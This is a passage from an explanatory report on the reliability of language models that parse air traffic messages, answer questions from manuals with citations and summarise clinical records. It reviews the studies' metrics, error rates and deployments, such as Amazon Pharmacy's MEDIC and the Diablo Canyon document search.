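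The thesis reports micro-F1, which pools the values from all fields before calculating the score. Llama 3.3 reached 0.95 on transcripts typed by people and 0.86 on the output of a speech recogniser that got about 15% of the words wrong. Both results were scored by hand, and "climb" counted as correct where the label said "climb to". With exact matching, the scores were 0.91 and 0.81. Accepting harmless differences in wording is reasonable, but Mekerishvili also labelled the dataset alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed with the labels.

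| Field | Times it occurs | F1 on human transcripts, scored by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 514 | 0.96 |
| Command | 514 | 0.96 |
| Value | 450 | 0.97 |
| Unit | 321 | 0.98 |
| Qualifier | 45 | 0.80 |
| Condition | 17 | 0.62 |

Conditions had the lowest score, but they hardly affect the overall score because they make up only 17 of 1,861 values. A parser that dropped every condition and got everything else right would score 0.995. But it would turn "climb after RIVER" into "climb", an instruction to leave the current altitude too early.

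### Weighting errors by their consequences

F1 gives a missed greeting the same weight as a missed runway. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, replace it with a score based on what could happen if the error went unnoticed. Five tower controllers in Beijing rated how much each kind of information matters. Callsigns received a weight of 1.00, runways and conditions 0.95, radio frequencies 0.30 and greetings 0.05. For each message,

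score = *r* × (weights of the correct critical fields / weights of all critical fields)

The factor *r* is 1 if the model identified the type of action correctly. Otherwise it is 0 for high-risk actions such as taxiing or holding, 0.4 for medium-risk actions and 0.8 for low-risk ones. An instruction to contact another controller has three critical fields, with weights of 1.00 for the callsign, 0.30 for the frequency and 0.25 for the controller's name. If the model gets only the frequency wrong, the message scores 0.81. If only the callsign is wrong, it scores 0.35, because the wrong aircraft may act on the instruction. Equal weights would give 0.67 in both cases.

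Researchers tested 11 models on 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi airport, without giving examples in the prompt. A Gemini 3 model had the highest average score, 0.69. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.68 and did best on a stricter measure, getting the action and every critical field right in 42% of messages. Most of the other models did so in 9% to 26%. The leading models found callsigns reliably, but several models identified fewer than one runway in five.

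Weighting the fields raises GPT-5.1's score from 0.75 to 0.88, but the penalty for a wrong action then lowers it to 0.68. So its main weakness was recognising the type of instruction. Looking at the parts of such a score separately can help people improve a parser.

GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to at most 0.07 on the output of standard speech recognisers, where it got almost no message completely right. Mekerishvili's much better result came from a recogniser tuned on air traffic recordings and a prompt that listed nearby flights. The measures and the traffic also differ, but a score on clean transcripts is a poor guide to how well a system will handle radio speech.

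*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, drew on ratings from 40 controllers in three countries. The researchers considered an ordinary weighted average too forgiving, because several correct minor fields can make up for a wrong altitude. They instead used a weighted geometric mean, in which a correct field counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.00001. The score for an action is roughly 10^(−5*s*), where *s* is the share of the total weight belonging to fields the model got wrong. An action with one wrong altitude scored 0.02, compared with 0.68 under the weighted average.

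Of the eight models compared without examples, GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 0.74 and a geometric score of 0.54. The gap between the two scores depends on the small value assigned to a wrong field. If that value were 0.001, the altitude error would score about 0.11 instead of 0.02. The ranking of the models is more meaningful than their absolute scores, and the main rankings stayed stable when the researchers varied such choices. The geometric score also correlated better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, at 0.68 compared with 0.44 for F1.

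Labelling conventions explain part of the poor performance without examples. Often the model found a heading but put the number in a neighbouring field. When the prompt included rules and examples, the share of headings that four models extracted correctly rose from 21% to 77%. The share of conditions rose from 19% to only 54%, so these remained a problem. A heading in the wrong field would still give a program wrong data, but it is easier to fix than a heading the model never found.

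Chang and colleagues also had models judge how dangerous the errors were in 1,000 constructed readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same parsing score, but GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. An airline that wants a second model to check the first would therefore have to test the second model on checking as well as parsing.

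### Prescription directions at Amazon Pharmacy

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a parser that ran in a working pharmacy. Its models are old now, but few later studies have measured a parser's effect on live work as directly.

At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians type the prescriber's directions in a standard form, and a pharmacist then verifies them. An error that the pharmacist catches is called a near miss. A typing error can kill a patient, for example if the technician enters methotrexate as once daily instead of once weekly. A system called MEDIC suggests directions to the technician and flags differences between the prescriber's text and what the technician types.

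MEDIC first tidies up the text with fixed rules. A small language model, trained on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and on synthetic variations of them, then picks out the verb, dose, route and frequency. This model labels words in the prescriber's text and doesn't write new ones, which leaves little room for fabrication. Ordinary code assembles the direction with the help of a medication database, and stops without a suggestion if it finds any of the following:

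- a conflict with the database
- more than one value for a core component, such as two doses
- a dose without a verb
- no frequency
- no dose for a tablet or capsule

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two other approaches on 1,200 prescriptions. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions would have caused 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and the best version of an early Claude model, given ten examples, would have caused 4.38 times as many.

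MEDIC outperformed the heavily trained model overall because it refused to give suggestions for the difficult prescriptions. It gave suggestions for about 80% of the prescriptions, a figure the researchers rounded for confidentiality. On those, the other model had only 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC. But the other model also answered the difficult remainder, with misleadingly high confidence scores, and made enough errors there to do worse overall. This is good evidence for using fixed rules, rather than the model's own confidence, to decide when a parser should refuse.

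In the live test, MEDIC reduced near misses by 33%, with a confidence interval of 26% to 40%. Near misses are errors that pharmacists caught, so the result doesn't directly measure how many errors reached patients. The study also left out directions with more than one line, which make up less than 2% of the total but are more prone to error.

### Newer trials in hospitals

Results from live use in 2025 and 2026 are harder to find, and none of the hospital studies here measures errors as closely as the MEDIC study did. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports a pilot in which radiologists used locally run models in their daily work. They saw great potential in using a model to assign diagnosis codes (a median rating of 9.0, with ratings up to 10) but rated the time it actually saved at 3.5. Checking a code took about as long as looking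 it up. Participants also reported critical errors in coding and in structuring CT reports, but only nine had tried coding and five had tried structuring reports, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

People also make mistakes when they extract data. *EviSearch* (2026), which describes a tool for extracting data from clinical trial papers, cites an audit of meta-analyses in which auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. The tool has several model agents extract the same data and sends a person only the items where their results differ.

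*Who Fails Where?* (2026) compares how people and three small local models fill in a 185-field schema from 49 ultrasound reports. People and models made different kinds of errors, and prompts aimed at critical fields helped little. The study recommends automatic checks for mechanical errors and human review for the fields where interpretation matters most. That seems a better use of a specialist's time than reading all 9,065 values, though it depends on someone choosing the right fields in advance.

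Comparing two answers to the same question can miss errors. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model answered 1,664 questions about patients' records, and an automatic grader marked 78 answers as wrong. The researchers then compared the answers with the model's answers to reworded versions of the questions. One answer was right and the other wrong in only 38 cases, so the model was wrong both times on at least 40 of the 78 questions. Where it gave the same wrong answer twice, a comparison would not detect the error.

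### Two thousand notices a day

Suppose an airline uses a language model to parse 2,000 notices a day with five fields each, and the model gets each field right 99% of the time. On average, it gets 100 fields wrong a day. If errors are independent, 4.9% of notices (1 − 0.99⁵) contain at least one error, or about 98 a day. Deterministic checks that catch 70% of those notices leave about 29 a day undetected.

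An accuracy of 99% per field is optimistic given the results of the NOTAM tests, where DeepSeek-R1 got 82.8% of notices fully correct. At that rate, 344 notices a day would be wrong, and about 103 of them would get past the same checks. Newer models may well do better, but an airline would have to test them on its own notices.

The checks also create work. If they wrongly flag 5% of the correct notices, they add 95 false alarms a day to the 69 real errors in the queue. A person then finds nothing wrong in more than half of the queue, and that kind of experience encourages automation bias.

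Real errors are rarely independent, because a single misunderstanding can spoil several fields in the same notice. If all five fields always failed together, the same 100 wrong fields would be in only 20 notices. Each of those notices would contain more errors but would also be easier to catch, because the checks would have five chances to find one.

Correlation across notices is more dangerous. If an authority adopts a new wording for partial closures and the model misreads it every time, a given check will probably catch all of these errors or none. In the extreme case where all 98 wrong notices have one such cause, and there is a 70% chance that the checks cover it, the average number of uncaught errors is still 29, but on any particular day the dispatchers would face either none or 98. An airline that looks only at the monthly average would not see the difference.

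The dispatcher who chooses between Calloway, Dunning and Eastlake also relies on errors in the three records being independent. If they are, and each record has a 4.9% chance of being wrong before the checks, all three are wrong about once in 8,500 cases. If the three airports use the same wording and the model misreads it, all three can be wrong as often as once in 20. It therefore helps to group a parser's test errors by wording and issuing authority, and to send new wording to a person until someone has confirmed that the model reads it correctly.

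## Can a reader rely on an answer that cites its sources?

A dispatcher can check a parsed notice against one short line of text. An answer drawn from an airline's manuals is harder to check, because the manuals may run to thousands of pages and the dispatcher sees only the passages that the answer cites. The dispatcher can read those passages to catch unsupported claims, but can't tell from them whether the search missed an exception elsewhere. The quality of the search therefore limits how reliable the answer can be.

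### From a manual to a cited answer

Retrieval with citations has five steps: splitting and indexing the documents, searching them, ranking the results, writing the answer and citing the passages.

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a system of this kind for people who prepare or review applications to fly drones. Its sources are the parts of EASA's drone rules on risk assessment. The researchers split the rules by hand into one passage per article or piece of official guidance, because automatic splitting can separate a requirement from its exception.

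They also had a language model rewrite the tables as prose so the search could find their contents. An error in the rewriting would be hard to notice, because the answer would agree with the passage it cites. The assistant stores page numbers with its passages, so a reader can go back to the original table.

The assistant searches in two ways. The first compares meanings. A small model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The second search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. A search by meaning can connect "soaked" with "wet", while a search by words is better at finding an exact code or form number. The assistant merges the two result lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

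score = 1 / (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second list)

A passage ranked third on both lists scores 0.0317 and beats one ranked first and tenth, which scores 0.0307. Agreement between the lists counts for so much that a passage ranked 50th on both (0.0182) also beats one ranked first on one list and missing from the other (0.0164). A rule that matches the question only through an exact code could therefore lose to vaguely related passages that appear on both lists.

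Another model then reorders the ten best passages, and a filter drops those with much lower scores. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B writes the answer. It receives at most about 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words.

Suppose the dispatcher in the invented example uses a similar tool to ask about landing on Calloway's shorter runway in the wet. Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | Failure | Example | Can the reader find it by opening the citations? |
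|---|---|---|---|
| Split and index | Outdated document | The index still has last year's rule for wet runways | Only if the passage shows its edition |
| Search | Missed passage | The dispatcher types "short runway", but the manual uses "landing distance available" | No |
| Rank | Right passage below the cut-off | General advice on wet runways displaces the exception for this aircraft type | No |
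| Answer | Misread passage | The model gives the crosswind limit for a dry runway | Yes |
| Cite | Citation that doesn't support the sentence | The sentence is right, but its citation leads to a section on de-icing | Yes |

Many readers may not open every citation, and even a dispatcher who does would have no sign that the search or the ranking had left out the right passage.

### Citation recall and citation precision

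*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of citation quality. One of them, citation recall, is the share of statements in an answer that their cited passages fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is different from the recall used to score parsers.

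Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation scores 0 if its statement lacks full support. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which means that two things are true:

- The cited passage doesn't support the statement by itself.
- The statement's other citations still support it when this one is removed.

Two passages that each supply half of the evidence therefore both count, because removing either would leave the statement without full support.

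Suppose the tool answers the dispatcher's question in eight statements with ten citations. The cited passages fully support seven of the statements, so citation recall is 7/8, or 0.875. The eighth statement gives a crosswind limit of 25 knots on a wet runway, but its only citation is to a passage giving the limit for a dry runway. That citation scores 0 for precision, as does a citation to a de-icing passage that the tool added to a statement about landing distance already supported by another passage. The other eight citations count, so citation precision is 8/10, or 0.8.

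The one unsupported statement is the most dangerous in the answer, but the recall of 0.875 does not reflect that. If the model left out the crosswind limit, recall would rise to 1 and precision to 8/9, but the dispatcher would be no better informed. A system can also get high scores by saying very little. Gao and colleagues found that copying the first two sentences of the top passage gives almost perfect citation scores, so they measured the correctness of answers separately.

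Neither measure detects an outdated document. If the index contains last year's manual and the model reports it faithfully, both scores can be 1 while the dispatcher follows a rule that no longer applies.

Gao and colleagues scored large numbers of answers with a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and found that its scores correlated strongly with human judgements. On open-ended questions, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked complete support from their citations. That figure is out of date because it comes from 2023 models, but the definitions don't depend on the model.

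### When the model did not use the source it cites

A cited passage can fully support a sentence without having influenced it. The model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training and added a suitable citation afterwards.

Gao and colleagues deliberately built a system in which ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any documents, and a program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each statement. On ambiguous factual questions, the answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as the 40.4% from a version that read five passages first. Citation recall was much lower, at 26.7% compared with 73.6%, but this still means that passages the model had not seen fully supported about a quarter of its statements.

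A supporting passage may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether today's answer is right. Whether the model used that passage to produce its answer matters when the documents change. If the airline lowers a crosswind limit from 25 to 20 knots, a model that uses the passage will give the new limit, but one that relies on its training may keep giving the old limit and cite the new page for it.

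An operator can test whether the model uses the passage it cites by changing a number in a copy of the manual and asking the question again. If the answer keeps the old number, the model isn't using the passage. A changed answer is good evidence that the passage influenced it, but not that the model will use the passage for other questions.

### What the drone assistant's test found

To test the search, Immordino and colleagues picked five passages and wrote three questions for each: one in the passage's own terms, one with synonyms and one with a different framing. They describe 15 questions, but the percentages they report for each type are all multiples of 25, which fits four questions per type, or 12 in total.

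| Question | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top ten | Answer fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the passage's own terms | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| With synonyms | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| With a different framing | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Assuming there were 12 questions, the right passage came first for ten of them. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The pattern in the misses is still plausible. Synonyms pushed one passage down to fifth place, and better ranking could move it back up. A different framing kept another passage out of the top ten, so reordering those ten could not have helped.

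Surprisingly, only half of the answers had full support when the questions used the passages' own terms, even though the search was perfect. The paper classifies none of the other answers as unsupported or incomplete, so it is unclear what was wrong with them, although it mentions gaps in the citations. It also reports how often the model "used" the right passage, but it counts any citation of that passage as use, so the figure can't show whether the passage influenced the answer.

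The assistant's prompt tells the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. If there are none, the model must reply with a fixed sentence saying that it cannot answer. If the passages don't settle the question, it must state what is missing instead of guessing. It may never claim that an operation has approval.

Despite these instructions, the assistant tended to give plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds when the search results were weak or the evidence was spread over several passages. The fixed refusal covers only searches that return nothing. Searches that return passages on a related topic are more dangerous, and refusal then depends on the model detecting that the passages don't answer the question. Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC instead used ordinary code to stop the system when a required part of a prescription was missing. A similar rule is harder to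 write for open questions, because nobody can list in advance what every answer must contain.

Immordino and colleagues propose a further program that would match each sentence with a passage and flag or remove sentences without support. This would catch fabrications but not omissions.

The assistant can also fill in a structured assessment. A user enters fixed categories such as the drone's mass and the type of airspace, and the model chooses, for example, the likely regulatory pathway. The researchers ran each of five cases ten times and took the majority answer. Repeated runs gave the same choice 91.7% of the time on average, but the majority answer matched hand-prepared labels only 81.8% of the time. For the regulatory pathway, the figures were 83.3% and 66.6%. As with the reworded questions about Finnish patient records, stable answers were weak evidence of correct ones. The results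 are also hard to reconcile with the described test, because five cases with one majority answer each can only give multiples of 20%.

The study is useful as a detailed design and a list of failures to look for, but it's too small to give an error rate an aviation authority could plan with.

### How much better do models answer with good evidence?

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, in radiology, and reported it in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions under six conditions. All 34 were publicly released models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, MedGemma, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-OSS families, and the researchers ran them locally. The results therefore don't cover models such as Claude or Gemini, which hospitals can use only through a supplier's service.

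The questions were text only. Before the test, a radiologist marked which answer options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. A wrong answer from among these options counted as a high-risk error. If the model consistently gave a dangerous wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly, that counted as dangerous overconfidence.

The six conditions differed only in the text that came with the question:

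- **No documents:** the model saw only the question and the answer options.
- **Clean evidence:** the radiologist wrote a short explanation that supports the right answer.
- **Clean evidence with a distraction:** the explanation had one extra sentence that was irrelevant or partly conflicting.
- **Standard retrieval:** a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, supplied the text.
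- **Agentic retrieval:** a system searched and reasoned in several steps and wrote a report for the model.
- **Maximum context:** retrieved passages filled all the space that the model could take in.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Answers contradicting the clean evidence | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 73.5% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
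| Clean evidence with a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence raised average accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, while standard retrieval raised it by only 2.5. The 2.5-point gain is smaller than the uncertainty in each average, which is about five points in either direction because there were only 200 questions.

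Search may not explain the whole difference. The radiologist already knew the right answer when writing the evidence, and explained in about 32 words why it was correct. A reference article is not written for the particular patient in the question, so even a perfect search of Radiopaedia might not reach 94.1%. Wind and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound for the same reason.

A rough calculation shows how far retrieval fell short of clean evidence. Suppose that retrieved text is either as good as clean evidence or no help at all. To raise accuracy from 73.5% to 76.0%, it would have to be as good as clean evidence for 12% of the questions (2.5/20.6). The same calculation for high-risk errors gives 26% (2.4/9.4). The assumption is evidently too simple, because the two estimates should agree if it were right. Some passages probably help a little, and others may mislead. On either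 estimate, retrieval missed most of the possible benefit.

In the other conditions, the models handled short, relevant evidence well, and every model family averaged above 90% when the evidence was clean. Adding a distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. Filling the context with passages left accuracy almost the same as with no documents and took about 50% longer. The weak point therefore seems to be getting from the question to a short, relevant piece of evidence, which includes finding the passage, selecting from it and applying it to the case. To isolate the effect of search, researchers could give the models the best existing Radiopaedia passages, as chosen by a radiologist.

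In 2.3% of answers, the model chose an option that directly contradicted the explanation in its prompt, even though that evidence was clean. A citation to the explanation would have made such an answer look supported, and a reader would have found the contradiction only by reading the source.

Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval but led to slightly more high-risk errors and clearly more dangerous overconfidence. Dangerous overconfidence fell in 14 models and rose in 18 compared with using no documents. A hospital that compared the two systems only by accuracy would choose the one that more often gives dangerous wrong answers with confidence.

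Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer changed the results by less than one point. Combining three models didn't solve the problem either. With standard retrieval, all three gave the same wrong answer to 6.5% of the questions on average, compared with 5.9% without documents. That difference is too small to attribute to retrieval, but models that receive the same misleading passage are not independent checks on each other.

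The high-risk labels depend on judgement. A second radiologist, who labelled all the options without seeing the first set of labels, agreed with 59.8% of the high-risk labels, so the comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute rates. The study is good evidence that the quality of the supplied text matters, but it scored only the chosen options and not the citations, so it can't show how often a radiologist who opened a citation would find support for the answer.

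### Keeping track of versions in medical device files

Medical device makers must keep a record of hazards and the measures that control them, and update it whenever the device changes. An answer that cites last year's requirement can therefore match its source and still be wrong. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that addresses this problem.

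The system would store each document with its version, date and type. When the model proposes a hazard or a control measure, it would have to produce a record that an engineer can review. The record would include the statement, the exact evidence behind it, the assumptions, any warnings about weak support, and the engineer's decision with a short reason. If a requirement changes, the system could find every record that depends on it and send them back for review.

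In the paper's example, a manufacturer changes how an infusion pump detects a blocked line and when it sounds the alarm. The system retrieves the related requirements, earlier hazard analyses, tests and complaints. The model then proposes that a delayed alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine for too long. An engineer finds that the file already covers blocked lines, merges the two entries and adds the new cause.

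The drone assistant is supposed to refuse to answer when its evidence is insufficient. The medical device system would instead mark doubtful proposals and leave the decision to an expert. Marking doubtful proposals suits hazard analysis, where a badly supported idea may still be worth investigating, but is less suitable for answering a dispatcher, who may act on the answer within minutes.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also suggest that experts rate whether a source directly supports a statement, partially supports it, does not support it or contradicts it. This is more informative than citation recall, which gives 0 both to a statement with one harmless unsupported detail and to a statement that reverses the rule it cites. These two errors should not count the same in safety work.

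The paper contains no test results. The planned evaluation would compare simple prompting, prompting with retrieval, and the full system on at least two devices, using cases the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Experts would measure missed hazards, unsupported claims and review time. The researchers say that listing more hazards would count as success only if the hazards were also better supported or easier to review. This condition is sensible because a longer list takes longer to check.

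An airline could catch outdated passages without the whole design. If every passage carries its document's edition, ordinary code can compare it with the list of current editions and block any answer that cites an old one. This check depends on someone keeping the list up to date, and it doesn't show whether a current passage was the right one to cite.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant, already uses a tool of this kind called Neutron Enterprise, made by the nuclear AI company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News reported the installation in November 2024 in *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. The plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), describes the tool's purpose as document search and retrieval in a statement that BenitoLink published as *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo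 Canyon*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* calls the plant the first in the United States to use generative AI. Atomic Canyon trained its models on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer.

In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), a PG&E vice president estimates that staff at the plant spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. The first users of the search software searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later in 2025, along with retrieval-augmented generation. The software runs on computers at the plant without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay there.

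According to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026), a PG&E representative said regular use of the tool began in August 2025. A consultant to Diablo Canyon's state-appointed safety committee saw a demonstration that December and reported that people still make the decisions and validate what the tool returns. He saw no significant safety concerns, but recommended that the committee review the plans often because the technology could affect safe operation.

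Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argues that the search is low-risk because workers can go back to their old methods if it fails to find something. The Markup adds that a wrong summary would not change the underlying documents. Both points are fair when a worker gets no result or goes on to read the procedure itself. They are weaker when the tool returns a relevant but incomplete set of documents, because the worker then has no reason to search again.

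An assistant can cite its sources accurately and still miss a relevant one, and this problem could matter more as the tools spread. In August, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that a related assistant, which cites source records in its answers, was available across the North American nuclear fleet. It can search reports of earlier events at nuclear plants by meaning as well as by keyword. An engineer who asks whether a certain valve has failed before can open every report the assistant cites. But if the search misses the one report that describes the same fault, the engineer may conclude that the fault is new, even if every citation is accurate.

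Neither Atomic Canyon's announcement nor the reports by The Markup and KCBX give an error rate. To measure one, a plant could have experienced staff write questions in the words engineers use, choosing questions for which they already know the correct documents. It could then count how often the search finds all of those documents. With 300 questions and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The plant should also include questions that its documents can't answer, to check whether the assistant's response indicates that the answer is missing.

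## What do summaries get wrong, and what do they leave out?

In the invented example, the dispatcher starts the shift by reading a half-page summary that a language model wrote from sixty log entries. If the summary mentions a fuel shortage at Dunning that nobody reported, the dispatcher can catch the error by searching the log for Dunning. But if it leaves out the shortage of fuel trucks at Eastlake, the dispatcher doesn't know to search for it and can only be sure of finding the omission by reading all sixty entries.

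### Why omissions are harder to find

In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman argue that missing material in a summary can cause much larger problems than irrelevant material, which readers can easily disregard. In their example, a case worker misjudges a person's free time and finances because a summary of the person's history leaves out a chronically ill relative whom the person supports. A program can easily list everything in the documents that a summary left out, but most of it doesn't belong in the summary, and only the reader knows which parts should have been included.

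A reader who already knows the source can more easily notice what a summary leaves out. A doctor who checks a note minutes after seeing the patient may remember a symptom that the note lacks. At a shift change, the outgoing dispatcher knows what happened overnight and the incoming one does not, so it makes sense for the outgoing dispatcher to check the summary before going home.

Even if a model rarely omits a fact, many of its summaries can be incomplete. Suppose the log contains 20 facts that matter and the model has a 98% chance of including each one. If the omissions are independent, the chance that the summary includes all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over 30 shifts, about ten summaries would lack at least one important fact. For 99% of summaries to be complete, the model could omit only about one fact in 2,000.

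The model may not omit facts independently. If the 20 facts form five groups of four, and the model keeps or omits each group as a whole, 90% of summaries are complete. But each incomplete summary is missing at least four facts, perhaps everything about one airport.

### Counting errors sentence by sentence

The most direct way to evaluate a summary is to check it against its source for both errors and omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors did this for 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts or processing steps, each using 25 transcripts.

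Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
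| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes (calculated) | 19 | 64 |

The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major fabrications, because omissions were much more common overall. The paper concludes that fabrications are more likely to lead to harm, because 44% of them were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That conclusion holds for a single error picked at random, but not for the total number of major errors.

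The two percentages are also calculated from different totals. Transcripts contain greetings, repetitions and small talk that no note should include. If only half of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the model would have omitted 6.9% of the relevant ones.

About 43% of the fabrications were plain inventions. Another 30% negated something relevant, and the rest mixed up topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated family-practice records, gives an example of an invented cause. One summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the blood test that would show control hadn't been done yet. The summary gave the correct dose, so a quick check of the numbers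 would have missed the error.

The 1.47% figure is an average over good and bad designs. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 fabrications. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

### What each way of measuring misses

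| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-by-sentence annotation | Unsupported sentences and missing content | Errors already in the transcript, and relevance to a reader with different needs |
| Severity grading | Errors that could change a decision | Rare, serious errors that don't occur in the sample |
| List of required facts | Missing items on the list | Unusual facts that nobody put on the list |
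| Language model as grader | Errors across many summaries at low cost | Errors that the grader and the summarising model share |
| Overlap with a reference summary | Different wording or content | Whether the difference matters |
| Overall ratings by experts | Summaries that readers find poor | Omissions, unless the experts read the source |

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* combined a checklist with a model grader. Clinicians defined the fields that a discharge summary from a newborn intensive care unit should cover, and a language model scored each field against the patient's full chart. The study separated omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions (items that the chart and the summary both covered but disagreed on). Separating them helps with repairs, because a contradiction may come from a misread value and an omission from a search or selection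 problem.

A list for the dispatcher's log might require a summary to include closures, crew changes and aircraft faults. Checking against that list would catch a missing closure but probably not the omission of the fuel trucks. A model grader without a list might also miss that omission if it ranks fuel trucks as low as the summarising model did. An airline would have to compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with those of experienced dispatchers.

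*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies in which fabrication rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the 30 tested their systems on data from elsewhere, and only one analysed the risk to patients. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions for patients, gives examples of fabrication and omission but no rates, because the researchers found such errors hard to label reliably.

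Reported error rates vary partly because some studies count errors per sentence and others per document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. According to the newsletter AI Health Pulse, 42% of the summaries contained a fabrication and 47% had a relevant omission. The 1.47% fabrication rate in the Asgari study is per sentence. Notes in that study averaged 29 sentences, and if each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, about 35% of notes will contain at least one. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask for error rates per document as well as per sentence.

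### Discharge summaries by doctors and by models

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. It is harder to check than a note on a single conversation because its source may be many days of records.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a comparison at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Each of 292 patients had two summaries, one written by a physician and one by a language model built into the hospital's record system. Eight clinicians scored the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

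| Median score | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The equal totals are misleading. The model lost half a point for omissions and gained half a point for brevity, but a shorter summary doesn't help a reader who needs to know about an allergy it left out. The trust ratings show the difference better. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.

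*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared narratives for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, reviewers found no difference in overall quality and had no preference, although the model's narratives contained more omissions and inaccuracies. Fabrications were equally common in both. The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' "fabrications" were information the physicians had not yet written in the notes. A model given only the notes lacks that information, so its unsupported statements deserve less credit.

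Handovers in an emergency department are more like the dispatcher's change of shift. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, the model's notes scored 4.00 for completeness, compared with 4.16 for the physicians' notes. The gap was wider for patient safety (4.06 for the model and 4.50 for physicians) and curation (4.24 and 4.76), so completeness ratings alone would have understated how far the model's notes fell short.

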